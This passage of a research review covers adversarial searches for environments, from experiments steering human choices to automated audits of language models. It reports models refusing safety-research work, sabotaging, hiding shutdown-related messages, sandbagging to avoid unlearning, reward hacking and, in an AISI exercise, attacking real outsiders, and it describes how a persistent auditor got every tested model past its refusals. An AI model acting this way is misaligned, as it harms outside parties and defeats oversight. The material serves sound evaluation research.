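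For each network, the researchers looked for the environment outside its training data where it predicted people's choices worst relative to the best network for that environment. The networks trained on environments found by the search had a smaller worst-case error at every stage. Random environments are often uninformative because the two coins tend to be similar and the machine tends to switch between them quickly, so the outcomes look like noise.

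However, this comparison favours the search. The networks trained on random environments had to predict behaviour in the five extreme ones, while the network trained on the extreme environments only had to predict behaviour in the random ones, which are probably easier to predict. The search also ran only once, so we don't know how much its success would vary between runs.

A second test avoids the first of these problems. Godara and colleagues used two new sequences, one with a switch and some false alarms, and the other alternating, with occasional repetitions. The network trained on the search's environments followed people's average predictions more closely than one trained on all eight random environments, although it had a third less data. But the researchers chose these sequences partly by hand, and both resemble environments that the search had found.

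Godara and colleagues also examined what the network had learned. Before the search, its predictions depended mainly on how often each outcome had occurred. Afterwards, they depended on which pairs of outcomes had occurred, and adding triples explained little more. They then sorted all possible sequences of 15 outcomes by the network's response. The original network separated sequences with many ones from those with few, while the final network separated sequences that alternated often from those that didn't.

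### Steering people's choices

Godara and colleagues used regret to choose experiments. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, instead looked for environments that push people towards a particular behaviour. They fitted a recurrent network to people's choices under ordinary conditions, then used reinforcement learning to train a second network, the adversary, against it. Some of their adversaries trained for hundreds of thousands of steps, which would have been impractical with people.

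In Dezfouli and colleagues' first task, people chose between two squares 100 times and earned a cent whenever a smiley face appeared. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay. It tried to make people choose one square, the target, as often as possible, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task. The network fitted to data from 484 people chose the target 76.4% of the time. A new group of 157 people chose it 70% of the time, compared with 50% for someone with no preference. The researchers suggest that possible differences between the two groups could explain part of the gap.

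The adversary succeeded mostly by hiding rewards. It let people earn a few rewards from the target early on, then assigned rewards to the other square when they were unlikely to choose it. If someone chose the other square, it briefly rewarded the target more often. Some people tended to return to the target after trying the other square and getting no reward, so the adversary placed a reward on the other square just after they had left it.

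These tactics work because people judge a square by the rewards they have seen and rarely check the one that seems worse. This is sensible when a square's chance of giving a reward doesn't depend on whether someone is about to choose it. The adversary made it depend on that by using a running model of each person's history, much like the opponent that moved the reward between two doors by reading the agent's memory. Even a Bayes-optimal player with an ordinary prior over slot machines could fall for these tactics, so a 70% preference for the target isn't evidence of irrationality.

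The most effective tactics also depended on the learner. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against a network fitted to Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each option's value. They then swapped the adversaries. The table shows how often each fitted network chose the target.

| Adversary trained against | Network fitted to Q-learning | Network fitted to people |
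|---|---|---|
| Network fitted to Q-learning | 73.8% | 58.1% |
| Network fitted to people | 55.2% | 76.4% |

If people learned like this Q-learner, the swap should have made little difference. The comparison therefore provides evidence about how people learn that the 70% alone does not.

The second task tested self-control. People saw 350 shapes and had to press a key for the 90% that were "go" shapes but not for the rest. The adversary could only reorder the shapes, and it had no access to anyone's responses. People made 11.7 errors on average with its order and 9.5 with a random one. It placed more of the "no-go" shapes towards the end, when people were more likely to press the key by mistake. Putting them all there would probably have backfired, because people would have had to stay alert for only a short time.

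The third task was a trust game with ten rounds. In each round, a person received 20 units and could invest some or all of them. The experimenter tripled the investment and gave it to the adversary, which chose what share to return. One adversary aimed to earn as much as possible. It returned a lot at first to build trust, then cut its repayments and returned nothing in the last round. Another aimed to make the two players' total earnings equal. If a person invested 10 units, the adversary received 30 and returned about 10, which left each with about 20. Both adversaries came closer to their goals than one that chose its repayments at random, though they did slightly worse with people than with the fitted network.

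### Hand-made patterns and a shared pool

Dan and Loewenstein (2019) introduced the task with two squares in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, which announced a competition to compare psychological principles with quantitative models as ways of influencing choices. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) report in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* that their entry outperformed all the others. They designed it by hand, without a fitted model, on the assumption that people like regularity.

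Their algorithm rewarded every second choice of the target, then every third, and so on up to every fifth. Choosing the other square interrupted the pattern. People chose the target 69.8% of the time, almost the same as with Dezfouli and colleagues' trained adversary. They earned about as much as they would have by choosing at random, and those who split their choices more evenly between the squares earned more.

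Shani-Narkiss and colleagues conclude that people value regularity for its own sake, or at least for the predictability or sense of control it brings. But their algorithm also hid the other square's rewards, so people had seen evidence that the target was better. Two quite different designs produced the same preference, and neither result shows how much of that preference came from valuing regularity.

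Researchers have also used fitted models to look for environments in which people do well. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) studies a game in which four players share a pool of 200 units. In each round, a "manager" divides some of the pool among the players, who keep part of their share and return the rest. Returned units grow by 40%, but the pool cannot exceed 200. If players keep too much, the pool empties and the game ends. The manager is the environment, and its score is the total amount that the players keep.

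Koster and colleagues trained networks to imitate people, then trained a manager against these virtual players. With real people, the manager produced about 150% more than the best of three simple rules. That rule gave each player a share proportional to what the player had last returned, so it permanently excluded players who returned nothing. The manager also withheld money from these players, but usually for only a few rounds.

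The results with people closely matched the predictions from the virtual players. One likely reason is that the virtual players were trained on several hundred games under many different rules, while Dezfouli and colleagues' networks were trained only on ordinary versions of each task. The virtual players also correctly predicted the success of a simpler rule that they had not been trained on. This rule divides the pool almost entirely in proportion to past returns until the pool is nearly full, then moves towards equal shares. It shares less than 1% of the allocation equally when the pool holds 150 units, and about a third when it holds 190.

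A search often leads to situations unlike those in the model's training data, where its predictions are least reliable. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), in *Deep mechanism design*, describe this as a paradox, because finding good rules requires a good model of people, but fitting that model requires data from people playing under those rules. One way out is to collect data and refit the model repeatedly. In a redistribution game they describe, about seven such rounds, starting from random rules, led to rules that players preferred to strong alternatives designed by researchers. Dezfouli and colleagues had also proposed repeating this process, and conjectured that it would often converge.

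### Are people fixed agents?

People learn during all these tests, but they can still be fixed agents, just as a maze-running program that remembers dead ends can. Someone who notices after ten flips that the results alternate, and starts to exploit the pattern, can be following a single policy throughout.

Testing the same person in several environments is a problem if they carry what they learned in one into the next. Someone who has just seen 50 alternating flips will probably look for alternation again. Godara and colleagues avoided this by giving each person only one environment, so the agent they tested was in effect a newly recruited participant rather than any particular person.

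If half of such participants got 95% of their predictions right and the other half 55%, the average would be 75%, which describes none of them. The differences can be large. *Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues) fitted small networks to people's choices in a two-option task and a go/no-go task with adversarial rewards. It found that people's behaviour beforehand predicted how susceptible they were to the manipulation (correlation −0.60), and that 36% resisted it. The environment that is worst for the average participant may therefore have little effect on about a third of participants.

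Koster and colleagues tested the effect of keeping people in the same environment for longer. Groups played three games in a row, either with a retrained version of the manager or with the proportional rule. From the first game to the third, the players' total earnings rose with the manager and fell with the proportional rule. A test that ended after one game would have correctly shown which was better but underestimated the difference.

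People's policies also depend on what they know about the test. The participants in the square-choosing task had no reason to suspect that rewards would appear where they weren't looking. Anyone who knew this might check the other square more often, and researchers would then have to search for new adversary tactics. Tacchetti and colleagues add that people who know their choices will be used to design the rules may choose differently to influence those rules. A model fitted to those choices would predict how people behave while trying to change the rules, which may differ from how they behave once the rules are settled.

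## Automated search for scenarios in which language models misbehave

An evaluator can restart a language model as often as necessary, and unlike a person it remembers nothing of earlier tests. Its environments are harder to search, because they consist of instructions, messages, files and the output of software tools instead of a few numbers. Evaluators therefore have a second language model, the auditor, write them. A typical search goes as follows:

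1. a researcher describes a situation or a kind of misbehaviour to the auditor
2. the auditor invents a scenario and writes the opening instructions for the target, the model under test
3. the auditor plays the user, and makes up a result whenever the target uses a tool
4. after reading the target's replies, the auditor changes its approach, returns to an earlier point in the conversation or starts again
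5. a third model, the judge, reads the transcript and rates the target's behaviour

The target is a fixed agent because its weights don't change during the search. The other parts of the search also have counterparts in simulated worlds.

| Part | Simulated worlds | Audits of language models |
|---|---|---|
| Environment class | Settings of a template, such as wall positions | Scenarios the auditor can write within the researcher's instructions |
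| Search procedure | An optimiser that works from scores | The auditor's choices during a conversation, and the researcher's revisions between runs |
| Score | Return or regret | The judge's rating |

The environment class has no clear boundary, since it depends on what the auditor can think of. The environment also reacts to the target. An auditor can decide what a file contains when the target opens it, after reading everything the target has written, whereas a maze's walls are fixed before the agent enters. The auditor resembles the opponent that moved a reward between two doors by reading the agent's memory. Two runs of the same scenario can therefore be quite different environments.

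The judge usually rates a behaviour, such as deception, so there is no return to add up. But impossible tasks cause less trouble here than in mazes, because a target can nearly always refuse a harmful request or admit that it can't do a job. A policy with a good rating therefore exists in almost every scenario, which makes the rating a rough measure of regret, except when people disagree about the right behaviour, for example about whether a model should report its employer to the authorities.

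### Exploring and measuring

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has released two free tools for such audits, Petri and Bloom. *Petri* (2025) describes the first, which is for exploration. A researcher gives the auditor a "seed" instruction, usually a few sentences long. In one example, the auditor poses as a partner in a wealth management firm. The target finds a file showing that tomorrow's update will make it recommend risky investments to every client, and the audit tests whether the target tries to prevent the change.

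The auditor can send messages, set the target's instructions, create tools, simulate their results, and roll back or end the conversation. Anthropic also lists "prefill", in which the auditor writes the beginning of the target's reply. Prefilling overrides part of the target's behaviour, which no maze search does, so an evaluator should separately report any misbehaviour found that way.

Rolling back lets the auditor try another approach from the same point. Early versions of the auditor used this poorly, with some repeating a request that the target had refused and others giving up after a single setback. Anthropic improved this by rewriting the auditor's instructions. It still relies on people for good seeds, because models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch.

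In a first trial, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models. Five models took turns as auditor and as judge, so each target produced 555 transcripts and received 2,775 sets of ratings. The judge rated 36 qualities, including deception of users and self-preservation. When a judge rated the same transcripts twice, the correlation between its ratings was typically 0.75 to 0.85. Some judges were biased. For example, GPT-5 rated itself and other OpenAI models as less misaligned than the other judges did.

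These ratings are useful mainly for comparing models, because they depend on the mix of seeds. If 10 of 100 seeds give a target the chance to deceive someone, and it does so in half of them, its deception rate is 5%. With 50 such seeds, the same target's rate would be 25%. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), which increased the number of seeds to 181, describes the mix as largely arbitrary.

The second version also made opportunities for misbehaviour less obvious by placing them later in the conversation and surrounding them with ordinary material. Several targets then took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that some targets had missed the opportunity, so a low rating can mean that the target never noticed what the auditor was testing.

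*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) measures a behaviour that researchers have already identified. One model works out what the behaviour involves, proposes many scenarios, and plays them through without rolling back. A judge then rates each transcript from 1 to 10. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score at least 7. Gupta and colleagues measured four behaviours in 16 models, with three sets of 100 conversations for each combination of behaviour and model.

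One test of Bloom used ten versions of Claude, each instructed to show a different quirk, such as flattering users, and compared each with an ordinary version. Bloom found a clear difference for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed just as often. The best judge's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human ratings of 40 transcripts.

The elicitation rate is measured on scenarios that a model wrote to produce the behaviour, so a rate of 30% doesn't mean that 30% of users will see that behaviour.

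Even the ranking of models can depend on the settings. Gupta and colleagues compared how strongly four Claude models favoured themselves when judging between options. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 if every setting gives the same order and 0 if there is no agreement. W was 0.66 when they varied the number of example transcripts, but only 0.38 when they varied how much the auditor reasoned. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still ranked as the least biased in nearly every configuration, so that finding is fairly secure.

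Anthropic has since combined the two tools. It reports using Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5 and handing Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. In Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, Bloom generates the seeds and rating criteria, and Petri carries out the audits. Meridian Labs also offers Dish, an add-on that runs the target inside its real product software, with its usual instructions and tools. This narrows the environment class to settings closer to actual use.

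### How much depends on the auditor

An auditor that accepts a refusal will find less misuse than one that keeps trying. *ANCHOR* (Song and Qi, 2026) tested how large the difference can be for coding agents, programs in which a language model writes files, runs commands and uses other software over many steps. Song and Qi drew 836 usable descriptions of harmful tasks from 5,770 published US court opinions.

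Song and Qi first trained their auditor on 598 examples of manipulative and callous behaviour, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for requests that kept the purpose of the original task and that a model did not refuse. The auditor plans a project, checks the files the target has produced and tries again after a refusal. For safety, a language model simulates the results from email, spreadsheets, databases and other applications.

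Five judges, all using the same model, then assess each run. The main score combines three numbers: the refusal rate r, the amount of help h the target gives when it doesn't refuse, and the scale c of the harm its work could enable. Both h and c run from 0 to 100, and the score is (1 − r) × (h + c)/2. For Claude Haiku 4.5, r was 0, h was 98.6 and c was 65.7, which gives about 82.1.

The table compares this result with Petri's for the same model. The last column is the score divided by the share of runs without a refusal, which shows how serious those runs were on average.

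| Auditor | Refusal rate | Score | Average severity without refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petri | 78.6% | 13.0 | 61 |
| Petri with ANCHOR's tasks, role-play instructions and a stronger auditor model | 82.6% | 12.9 | 74 |
| ANCHOR | 0% | 82.1 | 82 |

Most of the gap between 13.0 and 82.1 comes from refusals. When Haiku cooperated with Petri's auditor, the judges rated the result nearly as severely as with ANCHOR. ANCHOR's advantage is in getting the target to cooperate, which took 19.7 turns on average and as many as 38. When Song and Qi gave Haiku the harmful tasks directly, it refused every one.

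Training helped partly by making the auditor willing to do the work. In a test on ten tasks, the untrained auditor completed none because it refused to plan them. Petri was also built mainly to find subtler problems, such as deception, so a low score here does not mean it is bad at finding those.

ANCHOR brought the refusal rate to zero for all eight models that Song and Qi tested, with scores from 65.3 to 82.8. This is strong evidence that a model's refusal of a direct request does not predict that it will refuse a persistent user. The severity ratings are less certain because they are a model's estimates of what the target's work could achieve, and a convincing plan may not work in practice. Song and Qi also describe the setting inconsistently, writing in one place that a model simulated all application results and in another that the agents took real actions in a live environment.

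Smaller differences between auditors can matter just as much. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) kept the targets the same and changed only what the auditor could read. They used Petri with two auditors, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, and two targets, Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Each auditor worked with no extra material, with a real codebase for inspiration, or with transcripts of the target taking a related benchmark. They ran each combination 20 times, and three other models judged the results.

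The effects were clearest for reward hacking, in which a target faces an impossible coding task and uses an unintended workaround to appear to complete it. The table shows the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Auditor | Target | No extra material | Codebase | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
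| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |

The same target, Grok 4.5, appears almost faultless in one cell and close to the maximum rating in another. Across all pairs, the transcripts multiplied the odds of a higher rating by 24.7 (95% confidence interval 12.4 to 49.2), and the codebase multiplied them by 0.28 (0.15 to 0.52). For example, a run with a 20% chance of a rating above 5 without extra material would have a chance of about 86% with the transcripts and 7% with the codebase.

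The auditor apparently gained less from the target's transcripts than from the abstract supplied with them, which came from the paper that introduced the benchmark and clearly explained reward hacking. When Slater and colleagues supplied the abstract alone, most of the effect remained. In a second set of reward-hacking scenarios, with different wording, the transcripts had no effect.

Neither resource consistently affected the other two behaviours in the study, complying with harmful instructions and agreeing with a user's bad ideas. With only 20 runs per combination, the study could have missed moderate effects on them.

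The effect of the codebase is also uncertain. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave auditors real system prompts, tools and codebases. This made the audits harder to distinguish from real use but did not significantly change the rate of reward hacking. Slater and colleagues reran the scenarios and found that codebases lowered the ratings for three of the four pairs. They found only a weak effect in the same direction when they used Kissane and colleagues' yes-or-no grading. A yes-or-no grade can't show a drop from 4 to 2, for example, so the two studies may conflict less than they seem to.

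If the codebase does lower the ratings, the reason may be that the target behaves better in a realistic setting, or that the auditor searches less inventively when it has to work with existing code. Song and Qi's results do not settle this. When they gave their auditor tools for building realistic workplaces, the combined score rose slightly, from 82.1 to 85.9, but they studied deliberate misuse.

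### When an audit finds nothing

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models that help with safety research would secretly do it badly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, used a modified version of Petri to test Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.

Souly and colleagues built each scenario from four parts, rather than leaving the environment class to the auditor. The first two were the aim of the research, such as making a model less likely to protect itself from being shut down, and the task, such as writing training data or summarising experiments. The other two were whether the research would change the target itself or another model, and whether the target worked alone or with a user. The auditor then filled in the details, while a fixed set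 of instructions and tools imitated a coding assistant inside an AI company.

Rolling back makes it unclear how to report the results. Suppose the auditor tries four versions of a conversation and the target misbehaves only in the third. An evaluator could report that misbehaviour occurred, that it did not occur in the final version, or that it occurred in 25% of versions. Souly and colleagues distinguish all three measures. The first is closest to a search for the worst case. The second depends on when the auditor stops.

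They found no confirmed sabotage. The judge flagged a small share of transcripts, but human reviewers found that these were false alarms. In most, the target had given a reasonable justification for suboptimal work. An evaluator who reported the judge's results without reading the transcripts would have wrongly accused the models of sabotage.

The two newer Claude models often refused to help. They objected to some of the research aims, to taking part in their own training, or to making such broad changes without human approval. The aim of the research affected refusals most. Telling the target that the research concerned a different model made no overall difference, which counts against the idea that it refused mainly to protect itself.

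The auditor caused some of the refusals by making harmless tasks look suspicious, which it sometimes did because it had been instructed to look for misalignment. For instance, it changed a project on improving a model's mathematics into one on doing pupils' homework for them. When Souly and colleagues removed the pressure to find misalignment, refusals fell for Sonnet 4.5 but rose slightly for the Opus 4.5 preview.

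As with any search, finding no sabotage gives only limited reassurance. The models might sabotage research only when they are confident of getting away with it, and they may also recognise when they are being tested. UK AISI's shorter account, *Investigating models for misalignment*, calls for methods that search harder for failures while keeping the scenarios realistic.

Auditing models with known faults is one way to test how far a negative result can be trusted. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a human investigator and an auditing agent examined several models, including three trained to sabotage Anthropic. They identified all three and flagged neither of the two harmless models. Such an audit can therefore detect open sabotage, but the three models had not been trained to hide it, so the result does not extend to a model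 that conceals its aims.

### Would the behaviour occur in use?

A transcript in which a target misbehaves shows that the misbehaviour is possible, provided the judge is right. But the misbehaviour may depend on a conversation that no user would start or a reply that the target would almost never give.

Skapars and Manino (2026) measured the second of these gaps in *BLOOM-WILT*. They extended Bloom with a method that steers the target towards replies it would otherwise rarely choose. They counted how many ordinary replies to the same message were needed for the highest-rated one to match the average rating of a steered reply. In six combinations of model and behaviour, the number ranged from 11 to 898, with a median of 48.5.

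The ratings did not predict these numbers well. For one small model, steering raised the rating by 48 points out of 100 for political bias and by 44 points for encouraging self-harm. Matching the steered rating took 63 ordinary replies for political bias and 898 for encouraging self-harm. An evaluator who wants to know how common a behaviour is must therefore estimate its probability separately, as in the forecasts of rare behaviour.

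In ordinary use, Sonnet 4.5 twice refused to help Souly and colleagues with their own research, once when they had only asked it to format text describing their test scenarios. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that the refusals were not limited to the auditor's scenarios.

### Searching for a model's best performance

Evaluators also search for the tools, instructions and working conditions under which a model performs best. They use this process, called capability elicitation, to find out what a model could do for a capable and determined user. The score is usually success at a task, which is closer to return than a judge's rating of behaviour is.

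The conditions can make a large difference, as the text descriptions did in the maze tests by Guruprasad and colleagues, but more tools do not always help. To test auditing agents, Anthropic created AuditBench, a set of 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Anthropic gave an agent 13 sets of tools for discovering these behaviours. The agent did best overall with tools that used another model to generate varied prompts for the target. Some tools that produced accurate evidence on their own did not improve the agent's results, because it underused them or drew the wrong conclusions.

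A high score in such a search is good evidence that the model has the ability, but a low score may mean only that the search missed the right conditions. The winning prompt may have scored highest partly by chance, so the evaluator should retest it on new questions.

Conditions that bring out a model's best performance can also bring out its worst behaviour. In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* (Shivam, 2026) reports that AISI gave the agents internet access so they could find their own tools, and switched off misuse safeguards to measure their underlying ability. In ten runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. One tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected it.

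Nine of the ten runs involved Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these were nine of 43 runs with that model, or 21%. This failure rate comes from one exercise with unusual permissions, and the rate in ordinary use could be very different. An evaluator who recorded only whether the agents completed the exercise would have missed these actions.

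### What a bad scenario shows about a model's assumptions

One possible explanation for the attacks is that Mythos 5 assumed everyone it met was part of the exercise. Such explanations seem easy to check in language models because, unlike corridor agents, they often write out their reasoning and can answer questions about their situation.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation. As in the original incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, but its reasons did not support this conclusion. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results for models from other companies.

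The model's answers and its actions therefore suggest different beliefs. It may have had one view while working on the task and another when questioned. Or it may have thought that the people were probably real but cared more about completing the exercise. The corridors had the same ambiguity, because an agent's choices there revealed only the product of its odds and its values. If Mythos 5 gives little weight to harming strangers, its attacks are compatible with any belief about whether those strangers exist. The written reasoning does not resolve this, because a model can produce a justification that has little to do with why it acted.

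The same caution applies to apparently principled behaviour. In some of Anthropic's Petri audits, models reported their fictional employers to the authorities. This may not mean that they put the public interest above loyalty to a company, because models sometimes also reported a company for pouring clean water into the sea, although the documents made clear that this was harmless. They did so less often than when the wrongdoing was real, so the facts had some influence. Anthropic suggests that the models were partly playing a role in what looked like a story about a cover-up.

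## Testing explanations by changing one feature at a time

A program learns to play a platform game in which it gets a reward for collecting a coin. In every training level the coin is at the right end, and the trained program runs right and collects it. It may have learned to get the coin, or simply to go right. Both explanations predict the same behaviour whenever the coin is at the right end, so even comparing the levels with the best and worst scores can't distinguish them. A better test is to move the coin and keep the rest of the level the same. A program that seeks the coin will go to its new position, while one that just goes right will run past it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, mention a real agent that had learned to run right.

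A search for the worst level might also put the coin on the left, but that level would differ from ordinary ones in other ways, such as the number of enemies and the width of the gaps, because a search changes everything at once and keeps whatever lowers the score. With five differences, 31 possible combinations could explain the low score. The evaluator can narrow these down by undoing one difference at a time. If moving the coin back restores the score and removing the enemies does not, the coin's position is probably responsible.

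A controlled change can still mislead if it alters more than the evaluator intends. A coin at the left end may be farther from the start, so a program that seeks it could run out of time. The change also distinguishes only between explanations that predict different behaviour. A program that runs past the coin may be going right, or it may be heading for the wall at the end of the level. The evaluator would need another change, such as a level that ends on the left, to find out which.

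Language models need to be tested the same way, because a single transcript, such as one in which a model reports its employer, usually fits more than one explanation.

### Twelve factors in eleven environments

In AISI's *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) ran 628,653 tests on 23 language models, making controlled changes to the situations the models faced. They wanted to find out which features of a situation lead to "unsanctioned behaviour", in which a model acts on its own initiative against norms or people's intentions.

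The researchers built 11 environments, some of them variations on the same scenario. In one, the model picks out important messages for a chief executive and can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the model. In another, a user asks it to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and the unsanctioned action is not sending it. In others, it filters spam, reviews security alerts or checks transcripts of its own copies for cheating. A language model judged each run against a description of the specific action to look for.

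The researchers then varied 12 factors.

| Factor | Type | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Goal instruction | Strategic | Whether the instructions give the model a goal |
| Goal conflict | Strategic | Whether people in the scenario have aims that conflict with the model's |
| Threat | Strategic | Whether the model faces replacement, a milder threat or none |
| Oversight | Strategic | Whether someone will check the model's actions |
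| Efficacy | Strategic | Whether the unsanctioned action would achieve anything |
| Reasoning privacy | Strategic | Who can supposedly read the model's reasoning |
| Instruction against misalignment | Non-strategic | From encouraging creativity to forbidding deception, sabotage and the like |
| Independence instruction | Non-strategic | From acting alone to consulting people |
| Reasoning instruction | Non-strategic | How the model should think before it acts |
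| Filler | Non-strategic | How much irrelevant material there is |
| Date | Non-strategic | When the scenario takes place, from July 2024 to April 2026 |
| Reasoning tag | Non-strategic | The name of the tag around the model's written reasoning |

The strategic factors come from instrumental convergence, the theory that agents with almost any goal have reason to preserve themselves and gain resources. If a model acts for such reasons, it should misbehave more when misbehaviour would serve its goals and less when someone is watching. Järviniemi and colleagues admit that sorting the factors into two types was a judgement call.

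In each run, they drew a value for all 12 factors at random, rather than changing one and holding the other 11 fixed. Apart from chance, the runs with a goal conflict therefore contain the same mix of dates, threats and instructions as the runs without one, so the other factors cancel out in a comparison of the two groups. Each run also provides evidence about all 12 factors.

To separate the effects, they fitted a logistic regression:

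log(odds of unsanctioned action) = b + c₁(F₁) + c₂(F₂) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

The odds are the probability that the model takes the action divided by the probability that it does not. The number b sets a starting level for each model in each environment, and each function c gives the effect of one factor. Suppose a model starts with a 10% probability of taking the action, or odds of 1 to 9. A factor that doubles the odds makes them 2 to 9, or about 18%. A second factor that multiplies them by 1.5 makes them 3 to 9, or 25%.

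Järviniemi and colleagues use odds because very different changes can be the same size in percentage points. Rises from 1% to 5% and from 50% to 54% are both four percentage points, but the first makes the behaviour five times as common.

The formula assumes that each factor multiplies the odds by the same amount regardless of the other factors. If a threat affected only models that also had a goal, for instance, the regression would show a moderate effect of threats in general and would not show that the effect depends on having a goal.

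### Which factors mattered

Goal instructions, goal conflicts, instructions against misaligned behaviour and instructions about independence had the largest effects. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary of the study, reports that a goal instruction or a goal conflict multiplied the odds of unsanctioned behaviour by roughly 1.5. When either had a clear effect on a particular model in a particular environment, the effect was in the expected direction 92% of the time, so it is unlikely that a few odd scenarios produced the result.

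The researchers also compared the two types of factor by how much each improved the regression's predictions. In an invented example, strategic factors alone improve a measure of fit by 60 points, non-strategic factors alone by 50, and all 12 together by 100. The strategic factors contribute 60 points if they are added to the regression first and 50 if they are added last, because the non-strategic factors already account for the other 50. The average is 55 of the 100 points, so the strategic share is 55%.

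In the real data, the strategic share was slightly over half. It was between 30% and 70% for most of the 17 models with enough data to calculate it. UK AISI notes that other factors might have produced a different split, so "about half" describes these 12 factors and may not hold for language models in general. Still, the result is evidence against the views that misbehaving models are single-mindedly pursuing goals or only reacting to the wording of their instructions.

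Efficacy, meaning whether the action would change the outcome, had little effect on the models' behavior. A model that suppresses a message to change what happens next should have less reason to do so if the message will get through anyway. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that the consequences of an action mattered less to the models than the more prominent parts of the story. But the researchers controlled only the scenario, and the models may not have noticed that the action was futile. In one version, the only clue was a calendar entry showing that the user would meet the email's recipient later that day, whereas goal conflicts often filled several paragraphs.

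Even a strong effect can have an innocent explanation. In the environment with the urgent email, the Claude 4.5 models almost never showed unsanctioned behavior unless there was a goal conflict. When there was, they often asked the user for clarification before sending anything. This counted as unsanctioned because the email did not go out, but a careful human assistant might have done the same. The regression correctly identified the goal conflict as the cause, but it could not show whether the models were resisting the user or being cautious.

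The study found no clear change in the importance of strategic factors as models became more capable. More capable models did seem more sensitive to goal conflicts, though individual models differed widely. The effect of filler seemed to depend on the developer. It made Anthropic's models misbehave more and Meta's less, and had almost no effect on Google's.

These comparisons rest on uneven data. Claude Opus 4.5 took unsanctioned actions in only two of the 11 environments, and GPT-5 in only one.

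### Circular analysis

Järviniemi and colleagues study changes in behaviour because a high rate of any one behaviour has too many possible causes. Suppose researchers build a scenario in which a model interferes with its own shutdown. The model may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or the researchers may have accidentally found a way to manipulate it that would work just as well for other behaviour. Removing the threat of shutdown seems to settle the question, because only the first explanation predicts that the model will then behave better.

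However, this comparison can fail because of how researchers find such scenarios. Unsanctioned behaviour is rare, and the first versions of AISI's environments typically produced none. Researchers therefore revise a scenario until the behaviour appears. If they then use the revised scenario to explain the behaviour, they are doing what Järviniemi and colleagues call circular analysis.

In this version of their shutdown example, which uses invented numbers, the threat doesn't affect behaviour, but accidental details of the wording do. Most wordings produce misbehaviour in 2% of runs. The researchers write 30 versions of the scenario, all with a threat, and find one with a rate of 30%. They then remove the threat by deleting some documents and rewriting others. This also removes some of the accidental details, and the rate falls to 10%, so the threat appears to have tripled the rate.

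This is regression to the mean, in which something chosen for being extreme usually becomes more ordinary when it changes. Running the scenario again removes selection noise but does not fix this, because this version's true rate is 30%. The comparison is unfair because only the version with the threat went through selection, for 30 rounds. If the researchers had tuned the version without the threat instead, they might have concluded that threats make models behave better.

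The same problem occurs in simulated worlds. If an evaluator takes the worst maze found in a search and moves one wall, the agent's score will probably rise whichever wall it is, because the search selected that exact arrangement for its low score. To show that a particular wall matters, the evaluator should compare moving it with moving others, or make the same change in mazes that the search did not select.

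Järviniemi and colleagues tried each revision on random combinations of the 12 factors and aimed for revisions that raised the average rate of misbehaviour, so a scenario with a threat was as likely to benefit from the tuning as the same scenario without one. They also tried revisions on randomly chosen models, so that the environments would not fit one model better than the rest. They registered their research questions and planned analysis in advance, and listed the few places where they departed from the plan.

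The precautions make the comparison between factors fairer, but the environments are still atypical because the researchers designed them to produce misbehaviour. A goal conflict might have a different effect in an ordinary office.

### A misunderstanding that looked like a motive

A model's instructions can also make it appear to have a motive. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Kroiz, Singh and colleagues (2026) examined a test in which models seemed to do badly on purpose to protect themselves. The model learns that it is being evaluated for deployment, then reads a file called Documentation.md. According to the file, a model that scores above 50% on arithmetic will not be deployed and will instead undergo "unlearning", a procedure that removes abilities.

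DeepSeek R1 can answer nearly all of the questions correctly, but it scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs. The post gives the rate as 59.3% in its text and 60.5% in its figure without explaining the difference, which is too small to affect the conclusion.

Kroiz and colleagues read R1's reasoning and found that it often quoted a sentence from the test, "We want to determine whether you can be deployed". R1 combined this with the rule that high scorers would not be deployed and concluded that the user wanted a low score. Without reading that reasoning, an evaluator could easily infer that R1 was trying to avoid unlearning.

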